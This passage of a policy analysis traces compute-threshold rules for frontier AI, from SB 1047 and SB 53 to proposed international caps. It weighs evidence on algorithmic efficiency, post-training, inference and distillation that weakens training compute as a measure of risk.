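Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected to a threshold based on cost and computation. He thought it could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be as dangerous or more so. He also complained that the bill applied strict standards to the most basic functions of a large system, even if no one used the system for critical decisions or with sensitive data. The computer scientist Sara Hooker had made a technical case against compute thresholds that summer.

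Newsom agreed with Wiener that California should not wait for a catastrophe, and wanted rules based on evidence about how AI systems and their abilities were developing. Wiener responded that companies building a very powerful technology now faced "no binding restrictions from U.S. policymakers", Legal Dive reported.

Newsom's point about small models is a better argument for adding rules than for leaving large models without any. He did not hold to it very firmly either, since in September 2025 he signed another bill by Wiener, SB 53, which kept the 10^26 threshold. This time the main duties fell on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, who must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks and report serious incidents, normally within 15 days. The law protects whistleblowers but has no shutdown requirement. Brookings describes it as a choice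 of transparency over restrictions on what models can do.

Newsom may have accepted the same threshold a year later because a poor threshold does less damage when it triggers only disclosure. The new revenue test also addressed the complaint about start-ups more fully than the old cost test had. But it lets a laboratory with billions from investors and no product to sell train a very large model and escape the main duties.

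Before the final vote on SB 53, legislators removed its strictest provision, compulsory independent audits, which they had added in July 2025. The audits were to start in 2030, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection.

The version of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 set a threshold that combined 10^26 operations with a cost of $100 million, according to National Law Review's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* (2025). It also covered distilled models, which learn from a larger model's output, if they cost at least $5 million. This addressed the same loophole as the July 2023 proposal to count a model's ancestry. CSIS thinks lawmakers added the clause because of DeepSeek-R1, and later saw that other techniques could also produce small, powerful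 models.

New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025. The final version drops the provision on distillation, adopts California's revenue test, and leaves audits optional. The Illinois legislature went further in 2026 by approving SB 315, which requires audits.

### Proposals that would have required permission

The strictest American proposal came from a report that the State Department commissioned from a company called Gladstone AI. According to a March 2024 TIME article, the report recommended making it illegal to train a model using more than a certain amount of computing power. A new agency would set the limit, possibly just above what was used to train GPT-4 and Google's Gemini. Companies would also need permission to train and release models above a lower threshold.

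The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group in Washington, wrote the *Responsible Advanced AI Act* (2024), a bill to match the legislative part of Gladstone's plan. A developer who planned to use at least 10^24 FLOP would have to register the run, state the maximum amount of computation, and test the model every month. If the model scored 80 per cent on any of several listed benchmarks, it would be classed as of "high concern" and training would have to stop.

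For a high-concern model, the bill would have made four things illegal without a permit:

- assembling the hardware;
- training the model;
- possessing its parameters;
- releasing it.

Each permit covered one model or one collection of hardware, and a substantial change required a new application. Existing systems were exempt, and developers of self-driving cars, weather forecasts and other specialised tools could use a form of less than two pages. A company with the right permits could train a model of any size.

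The blogger Zvi, in *RTFB*, sympathised with the aims but thought the 10^24 threshold was too low. He worried more about the officials' discretion. They would score each application on factors including the applicant's reputation, so a company could follow every rule and still not get a permit. He thought an administration could use this to shut out newcomers or punish someone like Elon Musk, but he acknowledged that a determined company could easily game a purely mechanical test. Will Duffield of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, called the scheme an "abjectly unconstitutional system of prior restraint". Prior restraint is the legal term for a government stopping speech in advance, so his argument depends on courts treating an AI model as a form of speech.

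In Congress, four senators led by Mitt Romney published a framework in April 2024 to address the use of AI for biological, chemical, nuclear and cyber attacks. A bill followed in December, the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (S.5616). It covered models available to people in the United States that were trained with more than 10^26 operations and were either general-purpose or designed for fields such as biology or cybersecurity. Developers would have to run a government-designed evaluation before release and submit the results to a new office in the Department of Commerce. The office would have up to 90 days for its review and could prohibit the release if the developer had not reduced the risks enough. Anyone who knowingly released a prohibited model could go to prison for up to ten years.

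This veto power differed from a licence because the office did not have to review every model. The bill defined release as giving access to people outside the company, so a developer could train a model of any size and use it internally. The office could require tests only for dangers in the five listed fields, so it could not act on the risk that a model might escape human control unless that risk also involved a listed danger, such as an ability to conduct cyberattacks. The senators introduced S.5616 two weeks before that Congress ended, and it lapsed.

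In September 2025, U.S. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, whose 2023 plan had called for licensing, introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (S.2938). The bill covers loss of control over AI. It would require every developer of a model trained with more than 10^26 operations to take part in a Department of Energy testing programme and to hand over the model's code, training data and parameters on request. It would make releasing a model without taking part illegal, with a fine of at least $1 million a day.

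Under S.2938, the department would give the developer a report on the risks it found, but the bill sets no pass mark, and the department could not forbid a release because the results were bad. Within a year, the department would have to recommend a permanent system to Congress, including licensing requirements. The programme would also develop options for preventing or managing superintelligence, which could include nationalisation. The bill had not moved beyond its first committee by June 2026, according to LegisLetter's *S. 2938*.

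### Why legislators took the number and left the ban

The threshold of 10^26 operations was easy to accept in 2023 and 2024 because no existing model had reached it. The Assembly committee noted that the most advanced models had used about a tenth of that amount. Miotti's cap of 10^24, by contrast, would have outlawed ChatGPT. The committee also cautioned that a model trained with 10^25 operations might one day be dangerous and one trained with 10^26 might prove harmless, but it considered regular updates a good enough remedy for a rule that mainly requires tests.

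SB 1047's supporters distanced it from a ban. The committee wrote that the bill did not create a licensing system or ban any model for its size, and that its risk assessments broadly matched what the companies already claimed to do. In Congress, S.5616 calls for keeping the American industry ahead of foreign adversaries and open to new companies. A cap that bound only American developers would conflict with the first aim.

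Newsom also wanted evidence before choosing restrictions, as did the Senate bill's sponsors. The stated purpose of S.2938 is to give Congress test data on which to base later rules. Advocates of a cap agree that too little is known, but they conclude that restrictions should come first.

The companies' influence is harder to measure, but CSIS found that the bills with the heaviest duties failed, while more modest ones that matched the industry's own practice became law. States also faced federal pressure. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #57* reported that the House of Representatives approved a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws in May 2025. Congress later dropped it.

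OpenAI, which had asked the Senate for licensing in 2023, proposed in June 2026 that Congress adopt the California, New York and Illinois measures nationally and then override the states, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). The FRONTIER Act, a federal bill of July 2026, kept the threshold at 10^26. According to the Office of Representative Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the bill counts later modifications together with the original run, so a developer could not stay under the threshold by training in stages.

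## 2024 to 2026: evidence that training size is an imperfect guide to danger

### Hooker's case against thresholds

Neither Biden's executive order nor the EU AI Act explained why it set its threshold where it did. Sara Hooker, then head of the AI company Cohere's research laboratory, criticised this omission in July 2024 in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (Hooker, 2024). She accepted that larger models make some harms worse, since they produce more toxic text and memorise more private data. But those effects appear far below 10^25 FLOP, and nobody had shown that new dangers begin at 10^25 or 10^26.

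Some of her evidence came from a public leaderboard of language models. Among models with up to 13 billion parameters, the best scores averaged about 39 per cent at first and 77 per cent two years later. Small models also overtook much larger ones. Meta's Llama 3 8B, with 8 billion parameters, easily beat Falcon 180B, with 180 billion. Comparing parameters slightly overstates her case, because thresholds count operations. Those are usually estimated by multiplying parameters by training tokens. Meta trained its model on about 15 trillion tokens and Falcon's developers used 3.5 trillion, so Falcon, the weaker model, took about 5 times as much computation, not 22 times.

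Hooker also doubted that anyone could say in advance where danger begins. Code generation has improved fairly predictably across ten orders of magnitude of computation, while other skills have not. Each data point in a scaling law is a whole trained model, so researchers often have fewer than a hundred points to fit. Lawmakers want a forecast several orders of magnitude ahead, where such fits are least reliable.

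The executive order set a lower reporting threshold, 10^23 operations, for models trained mainly on biological sequences. A protein model called xTrimoPGLM used six times that much computing power, with no clear sign that it was riskier than its predecessors. A developer could also avoid the lower threshold by keeping biological data just under half of the training data, even though the model might learn much the same biology.

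Hooker would replace the fixed computing threshold with one that changes each year. Regulators would rank the year's new models on an index of several risk measures, including computing power, and examine the top 5 to 10 per cent. This suits an inspectorate with a small staff but not a ban, because some models always rank in the top tenth, however harmless they are, and the cutoff rises as the whole field becomes more capable.

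### A defence of thresholds as a filter

Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler, of the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, thought Hooker's paper lacked nuance but conceded much of its argument. In *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024), they call computation a "very crude proxy" for risk. Computation correlates with loss, loss with capability, and capability with risk, but each correlation is imperfect. For example, if each were 0.8 and nothing else linked the quantities, computation and risk would correlate at only 0.8^3, or about 0.5. Risk also depends on factors that cannot be determined from the model, such as how many people want to misuse it and how well society can defend itself.

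Heim and Koessler disagree with Hooker about what a threshold is for. They see it as a simple but crude way for a regulator to pick out the few models that deserve attention, much as European law singles out online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users for closer scrutiny. They would impose only inexpensive duties on models above the threshold, mainly notifying the regulator and testing the model, and base any more expensive ones on the test results. They think the EU AI Act mostly works this way, since a developer whose model exceeds 10^25 FLOP may still try to show that it poses no systemic risk.

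They also consider computation harder to game than the alternatives. A company can train a model to do well on a particular test without making it much more capable, but using less computation with the same methods produces a weaker model.

This defence does not extend to a compute cap, which imposes the most burdensome requirement on the basis of a crude measure. Heim and Koessler allow some precautions above a threshold, provided that regulators can withdraw them when tests show they were unnecessary. Under a cap, nobody trains the model, so nobody can test it. Because the accuracy of the measure alone would not justify a cap, its advocates have to argue from the size of the possible catastrophe, as MIRI does when it describes its own limit as a gamble.

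### How fast a fixed limit weakens

If better methods cut the computation needed for a given ability by a factor of r each year, it falls a hundredfold, from 10^26 to 10^24 FLOP, in 2 / log10(r) years.

For a long time the standard value of r was about 3. It came from Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress in language models*, by Anson Ho and colleagues. They compared how well 231 language models released from 2012 to 2023 predicted text, and used a statistical model to separate the effect of greater size from that of better methods. They estimated that the computation needed for a given performance had halved about every 8 months, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. The study covered only pre-training.

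Newer work that includes some post-training has mostly produced higher figures. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) puts models that took different tests on a common scale and tracks the computation needed to reach each level of ability. By its main method, that computation falls sixfold each year. Aaron Scher, in MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), looked at models from 2023 to 2025. For each level of ability, he drew a line through the models that had reached it with less computation than any before them. The median line fell 16-fold a year, and an average weighted by his own judgement fell 60-fold. Ho reviewed these estimates in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* in February 2026 and guessed that the true figure was about tenfold a year.

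Laboratory experiments point to slower progress. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues trained small models with and without the main innovations of the past decade. Their results imply a rate of about 2.2 for runs of 10^23 FLOP. *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* (Gundlach, 2026) holds the data and model size fixed and finds a rate of only 1.6.

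| Estimate | Yearly fall in computation | Range given | Time from 10^26 to 10^24 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach, fixed data and model size | 1.6 times | none | 9.8 years |
| Gundlach and colleagues, at 10^23 FLOP | 2.2 times | none | 5.7 years |
| Epoch AI, 231 models to 2023 | 3 times | 1.8 to 5.3 | 4.2 years |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 6 times | 2 to 50 | 2.6 years |
| Epoch AI, Ho's overall guess | 10 times | 2 to 50 | 2 years |
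| MIRI, median line | 16 times | 2 to 200, around a forecast of 20 | 1.7 years |
| MIRI, weighted average | 60 times | same | 1.1 years |

These numbers are unreliable. Companies rarely disclose training computation, tests go out of date within a year or two, and a trend line fitted to a handful of models can have almost any slope. For example, GPT-5 appeared about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed about as well with roughly a fifth of the computation. If that rate continued for a year, efficiency would improve by a factor of 5^12, or about 244 million. The statistical models have a different weakness. Ho's own model assumed that all laboratories have equally good methods at any given time, and a critic calculated that dropping this assumption could make the estimated rate of progress as much as nine times slower.

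Still, training methods have probably improved more than slightly. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, from August 2025, took about as much training computation as GPT-3 did in 2020 and does far better on MMLU, the test of general knowledge that PauseAI once used in its definition. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* reports that models that run on a personal computer usually match the abilities of frontier models in less than a year. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a 2024 study's estimate that training methods become 2 to 6 times more efficient each year. Even if efficiency only doubled each year, a limit of 10^26 FLOP would in under seven years allow models as capable as those that take 10^28 FLOP to train today.

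### Would methods improve as fast under a cap?

All of the estimates cover a period when companies were also making their training runs larger, and Gundlach and colleagues suspect that this matters a great deal. Ho's earlier study implied a total gain of 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023, but Gundlach and colleagues could account for less than 100-fold on small models using their own experiments and the published literature. Most of the remainder appears to come from changes that help large runs more than small ones. One was the move from an older design, the LSTM, to the Transformer, which almost all current language models use. In their experiments, the Transformer reduced the computing power needed by a factor of 6.3 at 10^15 FLOP and 26 at 3 × 10^16 FLOP. Another was a better balance between model size and the amount of data.

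If they are right, a cap would slow the decline in its own effectiveness. Developers who can't enlarge their runs would miss the extra savings in computation that come with size, so the computation needed for a given ability would fall more slowly than it has so far. This effect can't be relied on, because the experiments stopped at 10^18 FLOP and the researchers extended the trend by another five orders of magnitude to reach the runs that matter. Epoch AI also notes that models improved a lot in the year to February 2026 without much growth in training computation, and suspects that a larger part of the explanation is better data, which a cap would not stop companies from pursuing.

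### Reinforcement learning after pre-training

In 2024 Heim and Koessler expected the link between computation and risk to weaken gradually, and thought improvements made after pre-training were unlikely to let a model skip several generations. That September OpenAI released o1, the first of its reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. Developers train models to do this mainly through reinforcement learning.

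According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), most earlier language models used about 100 times as much computation in pre-training as in post-training. New post-training methods allowed developers to cut pre-training about tenfold with no loss of performance. As a rough illustration, Epoch takes a model that costs $200 million to pre-train and $2 million to post-train. With the newer methods, a model pre-trained for $20 million would perform just as well after the same $2 million of post-training. The tenfold figure comes from limited data and varies between tests. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* reports that reasoning models were as large an improvement as the Transformer on some tests.

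A law that counts post-training would record these operations but would greatly understate what they achieve. The gains from adding more of this computation should shrink as companies use more of it. Epoch cites an estimate that computation for this kind of training was growing tenfold every four months, and at that pace it goes from a hundredth of the pre-training computation to an equal amount in eight months. After that, a company can increase it only by increasing the whole run. So reinforcement learning looks more like a one-time drop of about tenfold in the computation a given ability requires than like a separate yearly rate of decline. A tenfold drop is still as large as the gap between the European and American thresholds.

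Kaplan points out that pre-training loss is independent of reinforcement learning, so two models with the same loss may differ widely in what they can do by the time customers use them.

### Computation spent on answers

A developer can also get more out of a finished model by running it for longer. The simplest way is to ask for many attempts and keep the best. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each independent attempt, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

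1 − (1 − p)^n

If each attempt has a 1 per cent chance of success, 100 attempts give a 63 per cent chance of at least one success, and 500 give more than 99 per cent. Repeated attempts help only where a person or program can recognise a correct answer. This is often easy in mathematics and hacking, but much harder in tasks such as planning a biological experiment.

If a model the size of DeepSeek-V3 writes 10,000 tokens per attempt, at 2 FLOP per active parameter for each token, 500 attempts take

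500 × 10,000 × 2 × (37 × 10^9) ≈ 3.7 × 10^17 FLOP

This is less than the computation that trained AlexNet in 2012 and about a ten-millionth of what trained the model, so it would not trigger any training threshold.

Tom Davidson and colleagues estimated in 2023 that techniques applied after pre-training can improve a model as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training computation would, a figure cited by Hooker and also by Heim and Koessler. The techniques include step-by-step reasoning, repeated attempts and some further training. Hooker adds that a user can give a model whole books, or sensitive biological data, that were not in its training data. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the price of a given test performance falls 5- to 10-fold a year, so these gains are also becoming cheaper.

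Two years after Hooker's paper, *Beyond Training* (2026) compared the existing threshold regimes and found that all of them count the computation used in training and none attaches a duty to inference. Heim and Koessler think this gap is limited because some inference techniques work better on larger models. A small model that uses a lot of computation at inference may match a somewhat larger one, but probably not one trained with thousands of times as much computation.

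### Learning from a larger model

In distillation, a large "teacher" model produces answers and a smaller "student" learns to imitate them. The student needs far less computation than it would to learn the same things from ordinary text. DistilBERT, an early example, had 40 per cent fewer parameters than the language model BERT and, Epoch AI reports, used 3 per cent of the training computation, yet it kept 97 per cent of BERT's performance. If that ratio held for much larger models, a student could get most of the ability of a 10^26 FLOP teacher using 3 × 10^24 FLOP, well below the European threshold.

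Distillation saves computation only because someone has already trained the teacher model. If the law counts the training of both models, DistilBERT took 103 per cent of BERT's computation. Distillation spreads existing abilities, but it doesn't by itself produce a model better than any that came before. Under a worldwide cap, companies could not legally train a new teacher with more computation than the cap allowed. They could, however, go on using models trained before the cap took effect to train small ones for years, unless governments withdrew the older models.

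### Smaller runs that beat larger ones

Until 2024, defenders of thresholds could say that the leading language models had consistently been the ones trained with the most computation, but this pattern stopped holding in 2025. *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, an article in the AI policy publication Transformer, gave that pattern as its main reason for keeping thresholds.

DeepSeek-R1 came close to o1's performance within a few months of o1's release, despite using less training computation. It used about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below the European threshold. A commenter on the LessWrong post *How to update if pre-training is dead* estimated that R1's May 2025 version used 100 to 200 times less pre-training computation than OpenAI's GPT-4.5. Distillation from other companies' models may partly explain R1's efficiency, in which case its own total understates the computation behind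 it.

GPT-4.5 was a disappointment. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, believed that OpenAI considered it worse at coding than one of Anthropic's smaller models. Its successor, GPT-5, would have needed about 10^27 FLOP for training compute to keep growing as it had in earlier generations. By Epoch's estimate, GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 and was still better at many useful tasks, including coding. OpenAI was under pressure from competitors and found it quicker to apply reinforcement learning to a smaller model.

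Anthropic told the writer Ethan Mollick, in a message quoted by Simon Willison, that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10^26 FLOP model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. Epoch AI estimates that most of the best models released in the two and a half years after GPT-4 were trained with less than about 6 × 10^25 FLOP, three times as much as GPT-4. A threshold of 10^25 FLOP would have covered most of these models, but a threshold of 10^26 would have covered almost none of them.

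Computation still mattered. In 2024 Meta released eight Llama 3 models, from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, within eight months, so their methods were probably similar. The blogger tmychow, in *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting*, used them to estimate how much more pre-training should help, and found that GPT-4.5 had improved on GPT-4 by at least that much. Epoch predicted in September 2025 that OpenAI would return to larger runs, and OpenAI did. GPT-6 Astra, which had the highest estimated training compute in Epoch's database, also ranked first on Epoch's index of general capability in September 2026. But it led Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 by only 166 points to 164, and trailed it in software engineering. Sam McCandlish's disclosure that most of that year's Claude models had used less than 10^26 FLOP also suggests that training size had become a poor way to rank the leading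 companies.

### What to count

Heim and Koessler would count only the compute used in pre-training. They argue that scaling laws describe pre-training, and that fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a finished model, usually adds about 1 per cent. The largest share they knew of for a language model was about 14 per cent. They also argue that other companies may adapt the same model hundreds of times, and recalculating for each version would be a heavy burden. A recital of the EU AI Act, by contrast, includes fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data.

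Reinforcement learning has made it harder to defend counting only the computing power used in pre-training. MIRI's estimate for DeepSeek-R1 is about a fifth higher than the figure for DeepSeek-V3, the model it was built from. That increase already exceeds Heim and Koessler's maximum, and later reasoning models have used much more post-training. If a cap covered only pre-training, a company could move as much of its work as possible into post-training.

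Synthetic data makes it unclear how much computation should count toward a model's training. If DeepSeek-V3 wrote a trillion tokens to train a new model, producing the text would take about 7.4 × 10^22 FLOP. Training V3 itself took 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, about 45 times as much. The European recital mentions generating the data but not training the model that generates it, while the July 2023 proposal on LessWrong would have counted both. Epoch AI doesn't settle which approach is right, though the choice can determine whether a small model is legal.

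A model's design can also make its training compute hard to count. DeepSeek-V3 is a "mixture of experts", which uses only some of its parameters at a time. An official who put all 671 billion parameters into the usual formula, instead of only the active ones, would get 6 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above the European threshold. Hooker would count the operations that trained every expert, even those a given answer doesn't use. She is less sure what to do when a developer trains several models separately and averages their answers or connects them in a chain. Each model may be below the threshold while the combination is more capable than any of them.

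What counts as an operation is also open to dispute. The American order counted "integer or floating-point operations", while the European law counts only floating-point ones, so training that used whole numbers could escape a literal reading of it. Heim and Koessler recommend the plain word "operations". Number formats also affect estimates of computing power based on hardware. A commenter on *My picture of the present in AI* thinks leading developers now mostly pre-train in 8 bits. If so, an inspector who assumed the slower 16-bit format would find half of the true total. Chips also sometimes repeat calculations to save memory, which can add a third to the operations they perform without improving the model.

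Heim and Koessler do not consider such details critical, because the largest runs grow about fourfold a year. That is reasonable for a threshold that triggers a report. A company just below a cap would interpret every detail in its favour, but even a twofold difference in the compute counted equals only about eight months of progress if methods improve threefold a year, and under four months if they improve tenfold.

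### Repairing the threshold

The usual proposal for dealing with more efficient training methods is to lower the limit on a schedule. This works only if regulators know how fast the methods are improving. If they assume a threefold yearly improvement and the actual rate is tenfold, the limit will be 37 times too high after three years. If they assume tenfold and the actual rate is 1.6-fold, it will be 244 times too low and will forbid much harmless work. Heim and Koessler propose that officials review the limit every few months. They think it might have to fall as fast as algorithms improve, but no faster. Better defences against misuse could justify a slower reduction, or even an increase.

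A falling limit also covers more developers. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecast that 165 models would exceed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, even with an unchanged threshold. That may prove too high, since CSIS counted only about 18 in May 2026, but a lower threshold would add many smaller companies and universities, which inspectors would also have to monitor. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) calculates that a model that needed 10,000 H100s to train in 2022 would need only about 1,000 two years later if efficiency tripled each year.

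Counting the computing power used across a model's whole ancestry accounts for distillation and training in stages, as long as developers keep honest records of where their data came from. For inference, the best available fix is a margin of safety. Heim and Koessler suggest setting the threshold perhaps ten times lower than current abilities would justify, to allow for techniques not yet invented. A tenfold margin covers the lower half of Davidson's range but not a twentyfold gain.

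Another fix is to combine several measures, as the EU AI Act does when it lets officials designate smaller models. Heim and Koessler would add capability tests or the number of users to a compute threshold. Capability tests can catch a small model that is unexpectedly good at biology, whatever the cause. They also capture the effects of reinforcement learning and distillation without requiring agreement on how to count the compute those methods use. Such tests may come early enough for a law that requires safeguards before release, but they come too late for a cap on training compute, because they can only show that the cap was too high after the model has been trained.

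The remaining option is to slow the improvement of training methods directly. PauseAI has suggested restrictions on publishing them, and MIRI's draft treaty would ban some of the research itself. If such a ban worked, a limit in FLOP would stay meaningful for much longer. The ban would have to cover work on data as well as algorithms, since Epoch AI attributes much of the progress to better data, and someone who filters web pages or writes exercises for a model may improve efficiency as much as someone who designs a new architecture. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* adds that AI may automate this kind of research relatively early, in which case existing models could keep reducing the compute needed for training while the cap stayed the same.

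## 2024 and 2025: draft limits fall from 10^27 to 10^24

The treaty that Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil drafted in 2023 would have banned training runs above 10^24 FLOP. A year later, Miotti helped write a plan that set the limit at 10^27, a thousand times higher. In November 2025, MIRI published a much more detailed treaty that again set the limit at 10^24.

No model had reached even 10^26 FLOP in 2024, so a cap of 10^27 would not have affected any existing product. Models had grown by 2025, and dozens had passed 10^24, so MIRI's cap would forbid companies to train new models with amounts of compute they already used routinely.

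### Two plans with a high cap

Miotti wrote *A Narrow Path* (2024) with Tolga Bilge, Dave Kasten and James Newport. They took the risk of human extinction as given and asked how countries could deal with it for at least 20 years by agreement, without one power imposing its will. They proposed a cap of 10^27 FLOP, a speed limit of 10^19 FLOP/s, and regulation starting at 10^25 FLOP. All frontier development would go through a single international institution, much as in the earlier MAGIC proposal.

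ControlAI, the campaign group behind the plan, also wrote a brief for governments, *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, which describes three licences. A developer would need a training licence for a run above 10^25 FLOP, and would have to submit plans for reducing the risks and shutting the system down. Data centres and cloud companies with more than 10^17 FLOP/s, or about 100 H100s, would need a compute licence and have to track their hardware and know their customers. Companies that build products on a licensed model would need an application licence, which they would get automatically unless the product made the model significantly more capable.

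Some prohibitions would apply to models of any size. Nobody could build an AI that improves other AIs, a system that can escape its designated environment, or a superintelligence. Developers would also need a safety case, a reasoned argument that the system will not use its dangerous abilities. The regulator could delete a system that broke these rules and seek criminal charges against its developer.

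On LessWrong, a reader of *A Narrow Path* expected its ban on AI improving AI to be either too unpopular to enact or too weak to be useful. A defender of the plan replied that the ban covered only systems that a computer finds through mathematical optimisation, not software that people write by hand. The reader pointed out that ChatGPT and nearly every other useful AI system are produced by such optimisation. Another reader thought the plan's main weakness was that governments cannot easily stop better algorithms by watching large data centres.

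Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute proposed the same cap. Aguirre (2023) had called for hard limits on the computation used to train and run neural networks, with security features in the chips to verify compliance. In March 2025 Aguirre expanded that paper into an essay, *Keep the Future Human*. Its chapter *How to not build AGI* suggests initial caps of 10^27 FLOP in total and 10^20 FLOP/s for the speed at which a model runs. Companies would have to report anything above 10^25 FLOP or 10^18 FLOP/s. Aguirre noted that no one had yet used as much as 10^27 FLOP, and was open to a higher or lower figure once people better understood how ability grows with computation.

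He called the cap a "somewhat blunt tool" that could probably prevent a runaway superintelligence but, unless it was quite low, would still allow AI powerful enough to disrupt society. His other rules therefore depend on how autonomous, general and intelligent a system is. GPT-4 was general, but it could not act for long on its own or match human experts. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, is expert but narrow.

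Under the tiers in *Keep the Future Human*'s *Appendixes*, a developer must register a system before training it if the system is strong in two of the three properties. If it is strong in all three, a national authority must also approve the safety plan in advance. Anything above the compute caps is prohibited until countries agree to lift them. Developers of systems strong in all three would also face strict liability, meaning they pay for harm even if nobody proves they were careless. A developer could avoid strict liability by using no more than a tenth of the compute the caps allow.

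Aguirre proposes that the United States move first. The president would ask every company that is based in the country, does business there or uses American-made chips to stop any run that might exceed 10^27 FLOP. The government would then press other countries to follow, and warn them that it might lift its own pause if they refused. Within about a year, companies would have to register runs above 10^25 FLOP, and fast clusters would need regular permission from a remote authority to keep computing. A treaty with China and other chip-making countries would come next, with an international agency that could lower the cap as algorithms improved. The risk that rivals would catch up under a US-only cap was small in 2025, because no rival was close to 10^27 FLOP and the American companies still had room to grow.

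Aguirre also endorsed *A Narrow Path*, but he thought it would take even more political will than his own plan because it called for a single international institution. Training runs have since nearly reached both caps. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-6 Astra used 94 per cent of 10^27 FLOP in 2026.

### Why limit speed as well as size

A training run takes at least as long as its total computation divided by the speed of the cluster:

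10^27 FLOP / 10^20 FLOP/s = 10^7 seconds, or about 116 days

10^27 FLOP / 10^19 FLOP/s = 10^8 seconds, or about 3.2 years

The higher speed is the peak of about 100,000 H100 chips, and the lower speed is the peak of about 10,000. At 40 per cent utilisation, the runs would take more than nine months at the higher speed and about eight years at the lower.

Hardly any company would spend eight years training a model. Epoch AI considers about nine months the longest run worth the money, and in that time a cluster limited to 10^19 FLOP/s performs about 10^26 operations at 40 per cent utilisation. If companies train on one cluster at a time, the speed limit in *A Narrow Path* in practice restricts a run to about a tenth of the operations that its cap allows.

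A slow cluster also gives the authorities time to act against someone who ignores the cap. ControlAI's licences seem to follow the same logic. A data centre just small enough to avoid a compute licence, at 10^17 FLOP/s, would take at least three years to complete a run that needs a training licence.

Aguirre's speed limit of 10^20 FLOP/s applies to running a finished AI system, which existing compute thresholds don't cover. Only an enormous number of copies working together would reach it. A model like DeepSeek-V3 uses about 7.4 × 10^10 FLOP for each token it writes, so linked copies running at the limit could together write more than a billion tokens a second.

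How Aguirre counts the total may matter more. Like the July 2023 proposal on LessWrong, his method includes the earlier computation that feeds into a model, but it also adds the computation used to produce the model's output. The count goes back to the last point where a person significantly changed the input. Trial models that people look at and discard do not count, so a company could still use a lot of computing power on experiments.

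Suppose a model took 9 × 10^26 FLOP to train and then works on a project without human involvement at the maximum speed. On a literal reading, it has 10^26 FLOP left and would use them up in 10^6 seconds, or less than 12 days. A large AI system could therefore not work by itself at full speed for long, although it could under a cap on training alone.

Aguirre conceded that both limits would be harder to maintain as technology improved. Faster chips will fit 10^18 FLOP/s into smaller clusters and perhaps eventually into one chip, so the rules would apply to more owners. He also cited a study in which the computation needed for a given level of performance in image recognition fell 2.5-fold a year. If the best AI systems improved at that rate, he wrote, a limit on computation would not stay useful for long.

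### A lower cap and a conditional pause

In June 2025, Al Ramiah and colleagues published a blueprint for a worldwide pause that used a figure of 10^25 FLOP, which GPT-4 had passed two years earlier. Their "Compute Pause Button" would cut off access to computing power through ceilings built into chips, limits on how chips connect, and a record of each chip's movements. They wanted it quickly because a forecast they relied on said leading companies could cross critical danger thresholds as early as 2027 or 2028.

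Other drafts would stop development only if there was evidence of danger. In March 2025, Scholefield and colleagues, two of whom worked at the nonprofit Existential Risk Observatory, proposed a treaty that would let developers train above a compute threshold if they accepted rigorous oversight. Auditors would examine the model and the company's information security and management. An international network of AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models, could pause development if it found the risks unacceptable.

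A 2024 proposal by Duncan Cass-Beggs and colleagues, which Scholefield and colleagues reviewed, went further and defined both limits by risk. Only an international laboratory could develop AI above a "tolerable" level of risk, and nobody could develop AI above an "unacceptable" level until adequate safety measures existed.

If the tests work, treaties of this kind stop harmless models less often than a fixed cap would. Scholefield and colleagues acknowledge that the tests are immature. Small changes in the wording of a question can greatly alter a model's score, and Britain's AI safety institute has said that evaluations cannot certify a system as safe. The researcher Luca Righetti, whom they cite, adds that a model that fails a test of dangerous biological knowledge is probably safe in that respect, but one that passes may still be unable to help a novice make a weapon. He suggests working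 backwards from evidence that would convince politicians, such as a randomised trial of whether untrained people could make a biological weapon with a model's help.

A conditional treaty must therefore specify whether officials have to prove danger or developers have to prove safety, because two treaties with the same threshold and tests could otherwise have nearly opposite effects. Righetti assumes that officials need proof of danger, which is slow and expensive to get, so development would usually continue. Miotti demanded in 2023 that developers prove safety. That requirement would usually stop development, because nobody knows how to provide the proof.

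### The limits in MIRI's draft

MIRI did not want to wait for tests. Scher (2025) outlined its plan in an August talk, *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) published the full draft that November in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. The agreement would create a coalition led by the United States and China and could last for decades. The coalition might lift the restrictions once researchers had a years-long record of solving AI alignment problems and broadly agreed on which methods would work for a superintelligence.

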